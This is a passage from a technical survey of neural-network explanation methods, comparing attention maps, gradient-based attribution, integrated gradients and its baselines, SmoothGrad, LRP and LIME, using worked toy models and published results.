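Jain and Wallace's narrower claim has held up. They argued that when an encoder mixes context into its vectors, an attention map alone is not enough to show that the network made its prediction because of the highlighted words. Wiegreffe and Pinter confirmed that networks can make nearly the same predictions with different attention weights, and wrote that this should give pause to anyone looking for one true explanation of a decision.

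*Attention is not Explanation* is too strong as a general claim. Learned weights are not arbitrary, and both the diabetes notes and the models without context show that they can track what a network depends on, but this has to be tested for each model and task. Wiegreffe and Pinter also defend attention maps as plausible explanations, but people cannot tell whether a map is faithful by judging how plausible it looks.

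### Words that push the other way

Attention weights are never negative, so a map cannot distinguish a word that supports the prediction from one that counts against it. A restaurant review might praise the "good service" and call the food "horrible garbage". If the model classifies the review as negative, an attention map can highlight both phrases in the same colour, even though the praise made that classification less likely.

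Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, measured how often the word or image region with the highest weight on the map lowers the model's confidence in its prediction. They removed that item and checked whether confidence fell. If it rose, the item had been lowering the model's confidence. They averaged the results over three ways of removing an item, since removal can itself produce unusual inputs.

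| Score | Yelp reviews | AG News topics | Questions about images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 31% | 28% | 40% |
| Weight × sign of its gradient | 16% | 18% | 27% |
| Weight × size of its gradient | 15% | 7% | 25% |
| Weight × gradient | 2% | 3% | 6% |

The table shows how often the top-scoring item had the opposite effect from the one its score implied. For raw attention on questions about images, this happened in 40% of cases, close to the rate expected from guessing the direction at random. Multiplying each attention weight by its gradient nearly eliminated these errors.

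In the two rows in between, using only the gradient's sign keeps the same top item and corrects its direction, while using only its size can change which item ranks first. Each change reduced the errors, but it took both to bring them close to zero. Raw attention therefore fails partly because it has no sign and partly because it selects the wrong item. Multiplying the weights by the lengths of the value vectors, as Kobayashi and colleagues proposed, did little to help because lengths are never negative either.

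Using the gradient does not fully solve the problem. Liu and colleagues found that almost every method made more errors in text classifiers with more layers, and that multiplying the attention weight by the gradient worked less well in transformers than in simpler models.

### Attention that looks right

If attention highlights the wrong words, one remedy is to train it on the words that people consider important. Zhong, Shao and McKeown (2019), in *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention*, did this for a network that predicts how one party in a sentence feels about another. In "I respect my collaborator", for example, annotators marked "respect" as the reason for the positive label. Training penalized the network when its attention differed from the annotators' marks.

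On MPQA, a collection of annotated news sentences, this made the network more accurate and its maps more convincing. Crowd workers who compared maps from the trained and untrained versions judged the trained attention sensible 93.3% of the time and the untrained 87.9%. They preferred the trained map in 34.7% of comparisons and the untrained one in 18.0%, and the rest were ties.

Zhong and colleagues then masked one word at a time to find the word whose loss most reduced the network's confidence. Ranking the words by trained attention put an average of about 17 words ahead of this one. Those words held 69% of the attention, compared with about 50% expected from a random ranking. The maps looked sensible to people but were worse than chance at locating the most influential word.

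Training attention on human judgments did work on a second dataset, about whether one thing is good or bad for another. When the network's prediction was correct, the average number of words to check before finding the most influential one fell from about 8.5 to 2. Zhong and colleagues suspect that the annotations caused the difference. Those on the second dataset were usually one or two words long, while those on MPQA were longer and included words such as "over" in "dissatisfaction over", which the network may not have needed. Crowd workers could not have told from the MPQA maps that the method had failed there.

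### Intervening on attention in current models

Replacing attention weights is harder to interpret in a transformer, because hundreds of heads attend to the input and the same information can reach the output by many routes. Researchers now tend to select a group of heads, change what they can attend to, and observe the effect on the answer. Vision-language models, which take an image and a text prompt, suit this approach because attention to the image is easy to separate from attention to the text.

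#### Heads that matter only in a conflict

*When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) tests models on images that contradict common sense. Given the prompt "The wolf is howling at the", the models continue with "moon" when there is no image, but tend to say "sun" when shown a wolf howling at the sun. Ortu and colleagues converted each attention head's output into scores for the possible next words, then picked the 20 heads that most favoured the image's answer and the 20 that most favoured common sense. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-NeXT, the heads that favoured the image's answer gave about 60% of their attention to the image, compared with an average of 22% for all heads.

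When Ortu and colleagues suppressed attention to the image in the first group of heads, accuracy on a standard test of whether an object appears in a picture did not change. Removing the image altogether reduced accuracy to chance. The model therefore needed the image for this task but did not need these heads to attend to it, even though they appear to be the heads it uses to get information from the image.

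In the conflict cases, changing attention did change the answers. Ortu and colleagues weakened attention to the image in the first group of heads and strengthened attention to the text in the second. This raised LLaVA-NeXT's share of common-sense answers from 27% to as much as 74%, and the reverse change lowered it to 16%. The same intervention on 100 randomly chosen heads had little effect. Because Ortu and colleagues changed both groups together, their results don't show how much each contributed.

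Ortu and colleagues conclude that the model uses these heads specifically when its knowledge and the image conflict. But the heads might also carry visual information on ordinary questions, and suppressing them would change nothing if other heads carry the same information. The picture test can't distinguish between these explanations, but it does show that heads can attend heavily to the image without being necessary for answering questions about it.

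The first group's attention maps were still informative about the conflicts. Blanking the image patches that these heads attended to most made LLaVA-NeXT return to common-sense answers more often than blanking the patches with the largest gradients. Blanking random patches made little difference. In a check on 20 images with Gemma 3, the heads typically gave the contradictory object 4.4 times as much attention as the background. The same ratio was 1.7 for gradients and 0.9 for random heads. A map can therefore locate the relevant evidence well if researchers first work out which heads to plot.

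#### Twelve ways to find visual heads

Researchers usually look for "visual heads" by ranking heads by how much they attend to the relevant part of an image. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (Kadir and Sonntag, 2026) tests how much the result depends on the details of the ranking, and whether the heads it finds matter. The experiments mainly use Qwen3-VL-8B, an open vision-language model.

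They showed the model strips of six pictures, asked about one of them, and measured how much attention each head gave to that picture. They varied three choices:

- The question named either a position ("What is happening in the N-th panel from the left?") or an object ("Find the truck.").
- They measured the attention coming from the last token of the prompt, from the tokens of the question, or from the tokens of the model's answer.
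- The pictures were either comic panels or photographs.

The researchers produced 12 rankings of the model's heads and kept the top 100 from each, about 9% of the total. When they split the data for a single ranking in half, the two halves agreed on at least 96 of the 100 heads. Switching between comics and photographs typically preserved 84. Changing the type of question preserved only 55, and changing the tokens from which they measured attention preserved 49. There is thus no single set of visual heads for an attention score to find, because the top heads vary with the images, questions and tokens used.

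Kadir and Sonntag then ran two tests on all 12 sets of heads. Steering forces the heads to attend to a chosen part of the image, to test whether the answer changes to match. Masking stops them from attending to the image at all, to test whether the model depends on them. In both tests, they compared each set with random sets that matched its number of heads in each layer.

#### Steering

In the steering test, the model received a grid of four photographs and had to choose among four answers, each matching one photograph. Kadir and Sonntag directed the selected heads first to the photograph matching the correct answer and then to one matching a wrong answer. The score was the difference in the probability of the correct answer between the two conditions.

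The 12 sets scored between −0.30 and 0.17, and none was clearly better than its random counterparts. One set averaged 0.148, for example, while the random sets matched to it averaged 0.147. Individual random sets ranged from −0.34 to 0.84. This variation casts doubt on earlier evidence from Gandikota and Bau, who reported in 2026 that a model's answers followed its steered "gaze heads" 83.1% of the time. Kadir and Sonntag point out that those heads were compared with only one random set.

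The strength of the steering may explain the result. Kadir and Sonntag used the default from Gandikota and Bau's code, which adds 10,000 to a head's scores for the chosen photograph before the softmax. Because softmax is exponential, this moves nearly all of the head's attention to that photograph, whatever the head normally does. In a small pilot, they added only 3. Two of the discovered sets then scored 0.87 and 0.79, while their random counterparts averaged −0.10 and 0.20. The pilot used only five random sets for each comparison, too few to establish the difference, but it suggests that the discovered heads may outperform random ones under gentler steering.

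#### Masking

The masking test used multiple-choice questions about what a photograph shows. Kadir and Sonntag measured how much masking lowered the probability of the correct answer, then subtracted the drop with an unrelated photograph that did not show the answer. The table gives the results for each set of 100 heads.

| Question | Attention measured from | Comics | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
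| Position | Last token of the prompt | −0.009 | −0.002 |
| Position | Question | 0.043 | 0.036 |
| Position | Answer | 0.017 | 0.038 |
| Object | Last token of the prompt | 0.002 | −0.002 |
| Object | Question | 0.116 | 0.126 |
| Object | Answer | 0.030 | 0.010 |

The average effect of the random sets was almost exactly zero. All four sets based on attention from the question had a larger effect than all of their random counterparts, while none of the four based on the last token did. The two strongest sets came from questions that named an object. Masking either of them lowered the probability of the correct answer from 0.995 to about 0.88, a larger effect than that of any of the 250 random sets Kadir and Sonntag drew for them. Only these two remained statistically significant after a correction for testing 12 sets. The other ten could not have reached significance after this correction,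 however strong their effect, because each was compared with only 20 random sets.

In a further experiment, Kadir and Sonntag masked the strongest set of heads from the photographs only while the model processed the question and the answer options, and the effect was as large as before (0.140). When they masked the set only at the last token, there was no effect (0.000). These heads evidently bring in visual information while the model processes the question and have finished doing so by the last token. A ranking based on the last token therefore selects heads at a point where attention to the image no longer affects the answers to such questions. Ortu and colleagues also intervened at the last token, which may partly explain why suppressing their heads did not affect the ordinary picture test.

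A stricter version of the masking test gave similar results. Using 120 new grids of four photographs, Kadir and Sonntag compared hiding the relevant photograph from the heads with hiding another of the same size, so that any general disruption would cancel out. The eight sets based on the question or the answer accounted for 25% to 53% of the largest possible effect, while the four based on the last token accounted for at most 1%.

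The pattern does not hold in every model. In two other Qwen models, the set found by measuring attention from the tokens of a question that named an object was also necessary, though the effects were smaller (0.054 and 0.029). In Qwen3.5-9B, a set based on the last token was about as necessary as the others, scoring 0.223.

Kadir and Sonntag also tested the most obvious candidates, the 100 heads in Qwen3-VL-8B that gave the most attention to images overall. Masking the image from these heads had no measurable effect on how well the model answered (−0.002), although an attention map would make them appear the most involved in processing the image.

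## Gradient methods: how the output responds to small changes

An attention map shows numbers from inside a network, and the output may hardly depend on them. Gradient methods measure how the output responds when an input changes.

### The gradient map

The gradient contains one number for each input x_i, the partial derivative ∂f/∂x_i. This is the change in the output f divided by the change in x_i, when x_i changes by a very small amount and all the other inputs stay fixed. A gradient map colours each input by this derivative or by its absolute value.

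Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, made such maps for an image classifier with 1,000 classes. They started from a linear model, in which the score for a class is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant, w·x + b, and the size of a pixel's weight shows how much the pixel matters. A deep network is not linear, but a linear function approximates it near any given image, and the weights of that function are the gradient at that image. A single backward pass computes the whole gradient by multiplying the slopes of the layers from the output back to the input.

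The maps contained information about where objects were. Simonyan and colleagues used them to draw boxes around objects in the 2013 ImageNet challenge, although they had trained the network only on class labels. Their method failed on 46.4% of the test images, with five guesses per image. The winning system, which was also trained on object locations, failed on 29.9%.

A word such as "waste" can't be changed by a tiny amount, so for text the gradient describes how the score responds when the word's embedding moves slightly, usually to a point that matches no word. An embedding has hundreds or thousands of entries, each with its own slope, but a heat map shows one number per word. A common choice is the length of the gradient vector. A large value for "waste" means that the score is sensitive to small shifts in its embedding, but it doesn't show how the score would change if "triumph" replaced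 the word.

### Saturation

At a = b = 1, the gradient of the either-input model is (0, 0) and that of the both-inputs model is (1, 1). The either-input model's output stops rising once a + b reaches 1, and here the sum is 2, so lowering a to 0.99 leaves the output at 1. In the both-inputs model, the same change lowers the output to 0.99.

Both gradients are correctly 0, but the output still depends on a and b, since setting both to 0 would lower it from 1 to 0. Researchers say an output has saturated when it levels off like this.

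Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate the problem with f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1−x), which is in effect the either-input model with a single input. The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 2, yet the gradient at x = 2 is zero. They argue that an attribution method should give a feature a nonzero score if changing that feature alone changes the output, and that gradients fail this requirement.

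Image classifiers saturate too. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) plots a classifier's output as a photograph brightens from black. The output for the correct class rises early, then stays nearly flat until the photograph reaches normal brightness. A gradient taken at normal brightness therefore misses the range where the output changed most.

### From gradients to integrated gradients

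A slope doesn't measure how far an input is from zero. One early remedy was to multiply each slope by the value of its input, which gives x_i × ∂f/∂x_i. In a linear model without a constant, these products are the terms that add up to the output. In other models, they may not add up to it. For the both-inputs model at (1, 1), the products are 1 and 1, which add up to 2, but the output is 1 because the formula includes a constant of −1. For the either-input model, the products are still zero, so multiplying by the input doesn't help with saturation.

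Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, collects slopes from a whole range of inputs. It starts at a baseline x′ that stands for absent features, such as a black image, and moves in a straight line to the actual input x:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The integral is the average slope along the line, and the factor in front is the change in feature i from baseline to input.

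For the toy models, we use (0, 0) as the baseline and (1, 1) as the input. Every point on the line between them has the form (α, α), so its inputs sum to 2α.

- In the either-input model, both slopes are 1 until the sum reaches 1, at α = 0.5, and 0 from there on. The average slope is 0.5.
- In the both-inputs model, both slopes are 0 until α = 0.5 and 1 afterwards. The average is again 0.5.

Each input travels a distance of 1, so each gets a score of 0.5 in both models.

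| Method, at a = b = 1 | Either-input model | Both-inputs model |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Gradient × input | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Integrated gradients from (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |

Integrated gradients fixes the zeros, but averaging the slopes discards where on the line they occurred, which was the only difference between the two models. Sundararajan and colleagues write that they did not address interactions between features or the logic of the network. The proofs about attribution cover what follows when different models get identical scores.

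The method does satisfy completeness, meaning that the attributions add up to f(x) − f(x′). Each small step along the line changes the output by the sum, over all features, of slope times distance moved, and these changes add up to the total difference. Software replaces the integral with a finite number of steps, so comparing the sum of the attributions with f(x) − f(x′) helps show whether it used enough. Sundararajan and colleagues usually found 20 to 300 steps enough to come within 5%, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000.

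The method also helped reveal a fault in a network that predicted the activity of molecules. Several atoms in one molecule received identical scores although they were bonded to different atoms. Further investigation showed that the architecture treated all atoms of the same type with the same bonds alike. Developers can thus use a heat map to spot a problem, which they then confirm by other means.

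#### Why a straight line

Completeness also holds for other paths. If a rises from 0 to 1 before b does, a gets 1 and b gets 0 in the either-input model, and the scores are reversed in the both-inputs model. Sundararajan and colleagues prefer the straight line because it is the only single-path method that always gives equal scores to two inputs with equal values and interchangeable roles.

Their broader argument that integrated gradients is the only method that meets a few reasonable requirements needed correction. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) recount in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that other mathematicians found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn supply four sets of requirements that only integrated gradients meets within a defined class of methods. Such a theorem helps only a user who wants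 those particular properties. To reduce noise, Kapishnikov (2021), in *Guided Integrated Gradients*, replaces the straight line with a path that moves the least important pixels away from the baseline first.

### Choosing a baseline

The formula for integrated gradients includes the factor x_i − x′_i, the difference between a pixel's value and its baseline value. A pixel that matches the baseline therefore gets a score of zero, however much the network's output depends on it.

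When a classifier correctly recognizes a black ball on a white background, a black baseline assigns zero to every pixel of the ball and the entire score to the background. A white baseline does the reverse, even though the network, the picture and the output are the same. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* shows this effect in a photograph of a killer whale, where a black baseline leaves the animal's black parts dark on the map.

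The same thing happens with tabular data. If a model has learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous and a patient's recorded value is 0, an attribution method with an all-zero baseline will assign none of the model's warning to blood sugar, even though such a value would be fatal.

Black is therefore a poor general stand-in for "absent", and researchers have proposed several alternatives for images. The table lists the main options the 2020 article compares.

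| Baseline | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| A single colour, such as black | Simple, and contains no object | Hides every pixel of that colour |
| The valid image farthest from the input | Differs from the input at every pixel | Contains a lot of information about the input |
| A blurred copy of the input | Fits the human idea of missing detail | Favours fine detail over even areas |
| Random noise | Has no fixed colour | Matches some pixels by chance, so it needs averaging over many draws |
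| Many images from the training data, with the scores averaged | Uses realistic images | Needs more computation to settle |

The article found no single best baseline. Removing the highest-scoring pixels lowered the output fastest, in most cases, when the scores came from baselines of training images or uniform noise. The blurred baseline did equally well when pixels were removed by blurring. In that case the test and the method share an assumption about what a missing pixel looks like, so the result is weak evidence about which assumption is right.

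The choice of baseline has a large effect on measured scores as well as on how the maps look. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) scored maps for 500 ImageNet photographs with a test called DiffID, on which higher is better. Integrated gradients scored 0.156 with a baseline of zeros, 0.272 with an average colour and 0.304 with a blurred copy of the photograph. A comparison between attribution methods can therefore depend on the baseline, which the map does not show.

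For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend an embedding of all zeros as the baseline. No real word has this embedding, but they report that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, so they treat the zero vector as the limiting case of an unimportant word.

Other proposals choose the baseline to suit the decision being explained. *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025) explains a classifier of tissue slides, and takes the baseline for a slide with a tumor from slides without one. Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, argue that a neutral input must lie on the decision boundary, where the network favours no class, and they search for a suitable point there. They tested this only on synthetic data. A neutral output also doesn't guarantee a neutral input. Sundararajan and colleagues warn that a tiny,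 carefully designed change to a picture of a microscope can produce a zero score for "elephant", and that using this picture as a baseline would leave traces of the microscope on the map.

The both-inputs model suggests that different baselines answer different questions. At (1, 0) its output is 0. Measured from (0, 0), where the output is also 0, there is no difference to explain and both inputs get zero. Measured from (1, 1), b gets −1, because the missing b keeps the output from being 1. Both answers are right for the comparison being made. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) counts an explicit baseline as a possible advantage because it shows which comparison the user is making. It also warns that an average state of a physical system may never occur, in which case the model will not have been trained on it. Sarpong and Commey want studies to report the baseline and the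 path with the map, which seems the least a reader needs.

### Why the maps are noisy

Gradient maps of photographs often look like scattered dots, roughly concentrated on the object. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) suggest in *SmoothGrad* that the scatter comes from abrupt changes in the gradient. Image networks are typically built from the function max(0, z), whose slope changes abruptly at zero, so the gradient jumps whenever a change in the input moves a z somewhere in the network across zero.

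In one experiment, researchers moved step by step from a photograph to a copy with noise too faint for people to notice. The network classified every image along the way correctly, but the slopes for a single pixel still fluctuated by amounts that were large even compared with the steepest slope in the image.

Depth probably makes this worse. According to *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (2017), the gradients of plain networks look more like random noise as the number of layers grows. This happens much less in networks that add each block's input to its output, as transformers do. The paper analyzes networks before training, so it can only suggest what happens in trained ones.

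SmoothGrad, the method of Smilkov and colleagues, makes n noisy copies of the input, computes the gradient map M for each and averages the results:

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) Σ_k M(x + ε_k)

Each ε_k is random noise with standard deviation σ. In the SmoothGrad experiments, a σ of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values worked well, and using more than 50 copies helped little.

The average removes swings in the slope that are narrower than the noise. If the either-input model receives a = b = 0.5, it is at its kink, where the gradient is (1, 1) just below and (0, 0) just above. Noisy copies fall on both sides equally often, so SmoothGrad gives about (0.5, 0.5), which summarises the neighbourhood fairly. At a = b = 1, however, noise of 20% almost never brings the sum of the inputs below 1, so SmoothGrad still gives practically (0, 0) and doesn't solve the problem of saturation.

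Smilkov and colleagues judged the smoothed maps by eye, on a sample of 200 images, because they had no correct maps to compare them with. They acknowledge that the dots in the original maps might describe the network faithfully. Either way, a smoothed map describes the average response to small changes around the image rather than the response at the image itself. *AdaptGrad* (2024) points out that the added noise also pushes some pixels beyond the valid range, and the slopes there add new noise to the map.

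### Small changes that rearrange the map

If slopes jump at kinks, a small change to the input can change the map substantially while the prediction stays the same. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, tested this on 512 ImageNet photographs that a network had classified correctly. They randomly raised or lowered every pixel by 8 brightness levels, which did not change the predicted class or greatly change the network's confidence. On average, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels stayed in the top 1,000. This held for plain gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, a method that passes differences from a reference input back through the layers.

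Random changes left the overall shape of the maps much the same, so a user who looks only at the rough location of the bright area is less likely to be misled than one who relies on exact pixels. Deliberate changes can distort the maps more. Ghorbani and colleagues altered a photograph of a truck so that the bright area moved to a cloud above it.

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further and altered images to produce maps they had chosen in advance. They changed a photograph of a dog almost invisibly until its map matched that of a cat picture. They tested six attribution methods this way, with 100 images for each. The predicted class never changed, and the outputs typically changed by about a thousandth.

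Their explanation is geometric. All the inputs with the same output form a surface, and the gradient at each point is perpendicular to it. Where the surface bends sharply, a short step along it changes the gradient's direction but not the output. A simple example is a model that outputs the larger of its two inputs, max(a, b). At (1, 0.99) the output is 1 and the gradient is (1, 0). At (0.99, 1) the output is still 1, but the gradient is (0, 1). The attribution has moved entirely from a to b, although each input changed by only 0.01.

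Dombrowski and colleagues prove that the gradient's direction changes by at most the surface's maximum curvature times the distance travelled along the surface. Rounding off the kinks lowers this limit, so they replaced max(0, z) with a smooth curve when computing the map, and recovered the original maps from manipulated images. For a one-layer network, they show that this rounding is equivalent to SmoothGrad with very many samples and a noise distribution that closely resembles the usual one.

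Ghorbani and colleagues think such results don't discredit the maps. The gradient correctly measures the network's sensitivity at each image, and that sensitivity differs between the two. In the max(a, b) example, both maps are right. The mistake is to assume that a map for one image also holds for similar images. A doctor who uses the bright area on a scan to decide where to take a biopsy needs an explanation that holds for similar scans, and a single gradient map doesn't provide one.

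### Which output to explain

Most gradient maps for classifiers explain the logit of the predicted class. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, found a basic problem with this. Take any function g of the input and add it to the logit of every class. The softmax formula then gives

e^(f_i + g) / Σ_j e^(f_j + g) = e^(f_i) / Σ_j e^(f_j)

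because the factor e^g appears above and below the line and cancels. Every probability stays the same for every input. But the gradient of each logit has changed by the gradient of g, which can be anything.

For example, suppose a classifier with inputs a and b has logits 2a for "cat" and a for "dog". The gradient of the cat logit is (2, 0). Adding 10b to both logits changes this gradient to (2, 10), so a map of the cat logit shows b as by far the most important input, although b has no effect on any probability.

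Ordinary training doesn't rule out such a shared term, because it rewards only the right probabilities. The argument applies to any explanation of a single logit among several classes, but not to a classifier with one logit for two classes, like the film review network, because that logit already represents the difference between the classes.

One solution is to explain a probability or its logarithm, which the shared term cannot affect. Another is to explain the difference between two logits, in which g cancels. In the example, cat minus dog equals a both before and after the change, with the gradient (1, 0). Using the difference also narrows the question to why the network favoured "cat" over "dog". A probability is harder to interpret because it can rise when evidence for the class increases or when evidence for a rival decreases. Simonyan and colleagues therefore used logits when they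 generated typical images of each class. Probabilities also saturate. With two classes, the slope of a probability of 0.99 is only about a hundredth of the slope of the logit.

Logit maps could be arbitrary, yet those of ordinary networks look sensible. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest this is because the logits also contain an implicit model of what images of each class look like, although a network doesn't need one to produce its class probabilities. In their experiments, gradient maps became more structured and informative when training brought this implicit model closer to the real images, and worse when training moved it further away. If they are right, a logit map may highlight what is typical of cats as well as what made the network choose "cat".

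### Changing the backward pass

*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reviews several popular methods that alter the backward pass to get clearer maps.

#### Guided backpropagation

In an ordinary backward pass, the signal travels back through a unit max(0, z) only if z was positive. Guided backpropagation also deletes the signal wherever it is negative. The resulting maps are very sharp, but they cannot show influences that lower the output, as Wang and colleagues note.

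These maps can also miss influences that raise the output. When written as 1 − max(0, 1−a−b), the either-input model subtracts the output of its only max(0, ·) unit, so the signal passed back to that unit is −1, and guided backpropagation deletes it. Both inputs therefore get zero at every point, even at (0.2, 0.2), where raising either one raises the output. Because signals have been deleted, the result is no longer the slope of the output, and it is hard to say what it measures. Tests with randomized networks, covered with the other tests of faithfulness, examine how much such maps depend on what a network has learned.

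#### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM stops the backward pass at the last convolutional layer of an image network, before it reaches the pixels. This layer has many channels, each a coarse grid that shows where some pattern occurs. Grad-CAM averages the slope of the class score over all positions in a channel to get the channel's weight, then adds up the weighted grids and sets negative totals to zero. The result is a smooth patch over part of the image, which avoids the scattered dots but cannot show which pixels within the patch mattered.

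#### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output score and divides it among the units that fed into it, in proportion to what each contributed. If one unit contributed 3 and another contributed 1, they receive three quarters and one quarter of the score. The method repeats this for every layer down to the input. The total stays the same at each layer, a property called conservation.

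Proportional shares become extreme when contributions nearly cancel. For example, contributions of 3 and −2.9 sum to 0.1, so their shares are 30 and −29. To limit this, some versions of LRP add a small number to the sum, and others count only positive weights.

*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) proves that a standard version of LRP amounts to backpropagation with a modified slope for each unit, although LRP looks quite unlike a gradient. Sarpong and Commey note that this version reduces to gradient times input in networks that use max(0, z) and have no constant terms. The more elaborate LRP rules can give different maps, some of which depend on how a network computes its function as well as on the function itself. This dependence matters for explaining mechanisms.

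### Versions for transformers

LRP is harder to apply to transformers because an attention head multiplies attention weights by value vectors, and both depend on the input, so the contributions don't simply add up as they do in an ordinary layer. The steps that rescale vectors between layers cause a similar problem. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) reports that early adaptations of LRP to transformers applied its rules inside the attention blocks but didn't pass relevance through the feed-forward blocks.

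AttnLRP (Achtibat et al., 2024) adds rules for the attention and rescaling steps. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) describes an efficient form of it as gradient times input, with modified slopes at the nonlinear, attention and rescaling steps. This form takes one backward pass. Unlike an attention map or rollout, AttnLRP follows the content that heads move, through the value vectors and feed-forward steps, to a chosen output, but somebody still has to choose the rules.

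*Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) presents a set of methods that use ordinary gradients to explain a different target, the final vector y from which a language model computes its logits. For a chosen direction v in the space of such vectors, the methods calculate how far a small change to each input token can move y in that direction. The score of token t is ‖vᵀJ_t‖, where J_t is the matrix of derivatives of y with respect to that token's embedding. One backward pass gives the scores of all tokens.

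The three versions differ in their choice of v:

- Semantic Scope uses the direction that raises the logit of one chosen token, so it is an ordinary logit gradient.
- Fisher Scope uses the direction in which a small movement of y changes the whole set of probabilities most.
- Temperature Scope uses the direction of y itself, because a longer y makes the model more confident without changing the order of the tokens.

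Fisher Scope is useful where many next words are acceptable, as in translation. When a small Llama model translated a line of Dante with no close English equivalent, its probabilities were spread over several phrasings, so explaining any single one would have been arbitrary. Fisher Scope also avoids the problem that Srinivas and Fleuret found, because it depends on the probabilities, which don't change when the same term is added to every logit.

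Semantic Scope doesn't have this protection. In one example, it traced the word "liberal" to "Columbia" and "conservative" to "the South" in a description of a person. That is a good reason to suspect a political stereotype, which could be tested by rerunning the model with other places.

In token-removal tests, the Fisher and Temperature versions outperformed established gradient methods in 10 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. All three versions still rely on slopes at a single point, so any of them can give a low score to a token whose effect has saturated.

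### Where gradients are right

Most of these difficulties disappear in a linear model. Its gradient is the list of weights w, which is the same at every input, so it does not saturate, SmoothGrad leaves it unchanged, and small changes to the input cannot alter the map. Raising x_i by any amount changes the output by w_i times that amount. Integrated gradients gives w_i(x_i − x′_i) along every path, so the only choice left is the baseline x′.

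For other models, the gradient is accurate for small enough changes. In a network built only from weighted sums and max(0, z), it predicts the output exactly until the input crosses the nearest kink. The kink may be far away. In the either-input model at (1, 1), the gradient correctly predicts that the output stays at 1 even if a falls to 0. In a deep image network, the kink may be so close that the change needed to reach it is invisible, as Smilkov and colleagues found. If a blood pressure reading might be off by one unit, the gradient estimates how much that error would change the prediction, and rerunning the model with the altered reading shows whether one unit was small enough for the estimate to be accurate.

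## Removal methods and Shapley values: what happens when an input is taken away

Another way to find out whether a model depends on an input is to take the input away and run the model again. Removal methods need only inputs and outputs, so they also work on models without gradients, such as decision trees, and on models whose weights are secret.

### Leave-one-out

The simplest removal method, leave-one-out, removes one feature at a time and scores it by how much the output falls. In the toy models, removing an input means setting it to 0. At a = b = 1, removing either input leaves the either-input model's output at 1, so a and b both score 0. The same removal lowers the both-inputs model's output from 1 to 0, so a and b both score 1.

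The gradient gives the same numbers at this point, but leave-one-out handles saturation better because it removes the input completely instead of changing it slightly. It misses an input's influence only when another feature can compensate for its removal.

Text often contains two negative words, either of which is enough for a negative verdict. Removing one word at a time then gives both a score of zero, even though the verdict depends on having at least one of them. Removing words in pairs would reveal this dependence, but a third such word would hide it again. The scores also lack completeness. Removing both inputs lowers the output by 1 in both the either-input model and the both-inputs model, but the scores add up to 0 in the first and 2 in the second.

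Zero credit can still be the right answer when the question is what would change if one input were removed. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) retells an example about beetles that grow long wings at certain temperatures if they carry either of two mutations. For a beetle with both mutations, leave-one-out gives the temperature full credit and each mutation none. This matches how people tend to explain such cases, because the wings would not have grown long without the right temperature, while removing either mutation alone would have changed nothing.

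### LIME

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), removes features in random combinations and fits a simple formula to the results. For a text, it works as follows:

1. Treat every word as a switch that is 1 if the word is present and 0 if it is absent.
2. Make several thousand copies of the text, each with a random set of words switched off.
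3. Run the model on every copy.
4. Give each copy the weight exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original text and σ is the width of the neighbourhood.
5. Fit a weighted linear formula that predicts the outputs from the switches, using no more than a chosen number of words. The coefficients are the scores.

For photographs, the switches control patches of similar pixels, and LIME greys out the patches that are off.

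Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that sorted online posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy. The top words for one post included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to "Atheism". The classifier's high accuracy had hidden the fact that it had learned from the posts' headers.

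#### The size of the neighbourhood

The toy models show how much LIME's scores depend on σ. Suppose LIME samples the four combinations of a and b equally often and measures D as the straight-line distance between the switches. Each removed input multiplies a copy's weight by q = exp(−1/σ²). The fitted coefficient for each input is q/(1+q) in the either-input model and 1/(1+q) in the both-inputs model.

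| Neighbourhood | Either-input model | Both-inputs model |
|---|---|---|
| Very narrow (q near 0) | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Medium (q = 0.25) | (0.2, 0.2) | (0.8, 0.8) |
| Very wide (q near 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |

With a narrow neighbourhood, LIME counts only the copies with one input removed, so it becomes leave-one-out. With a wide one, it gives the two models the same scores. Each row correctly describes the best linear fit over a different set of copies, but a heat map rarely shows which set was used.

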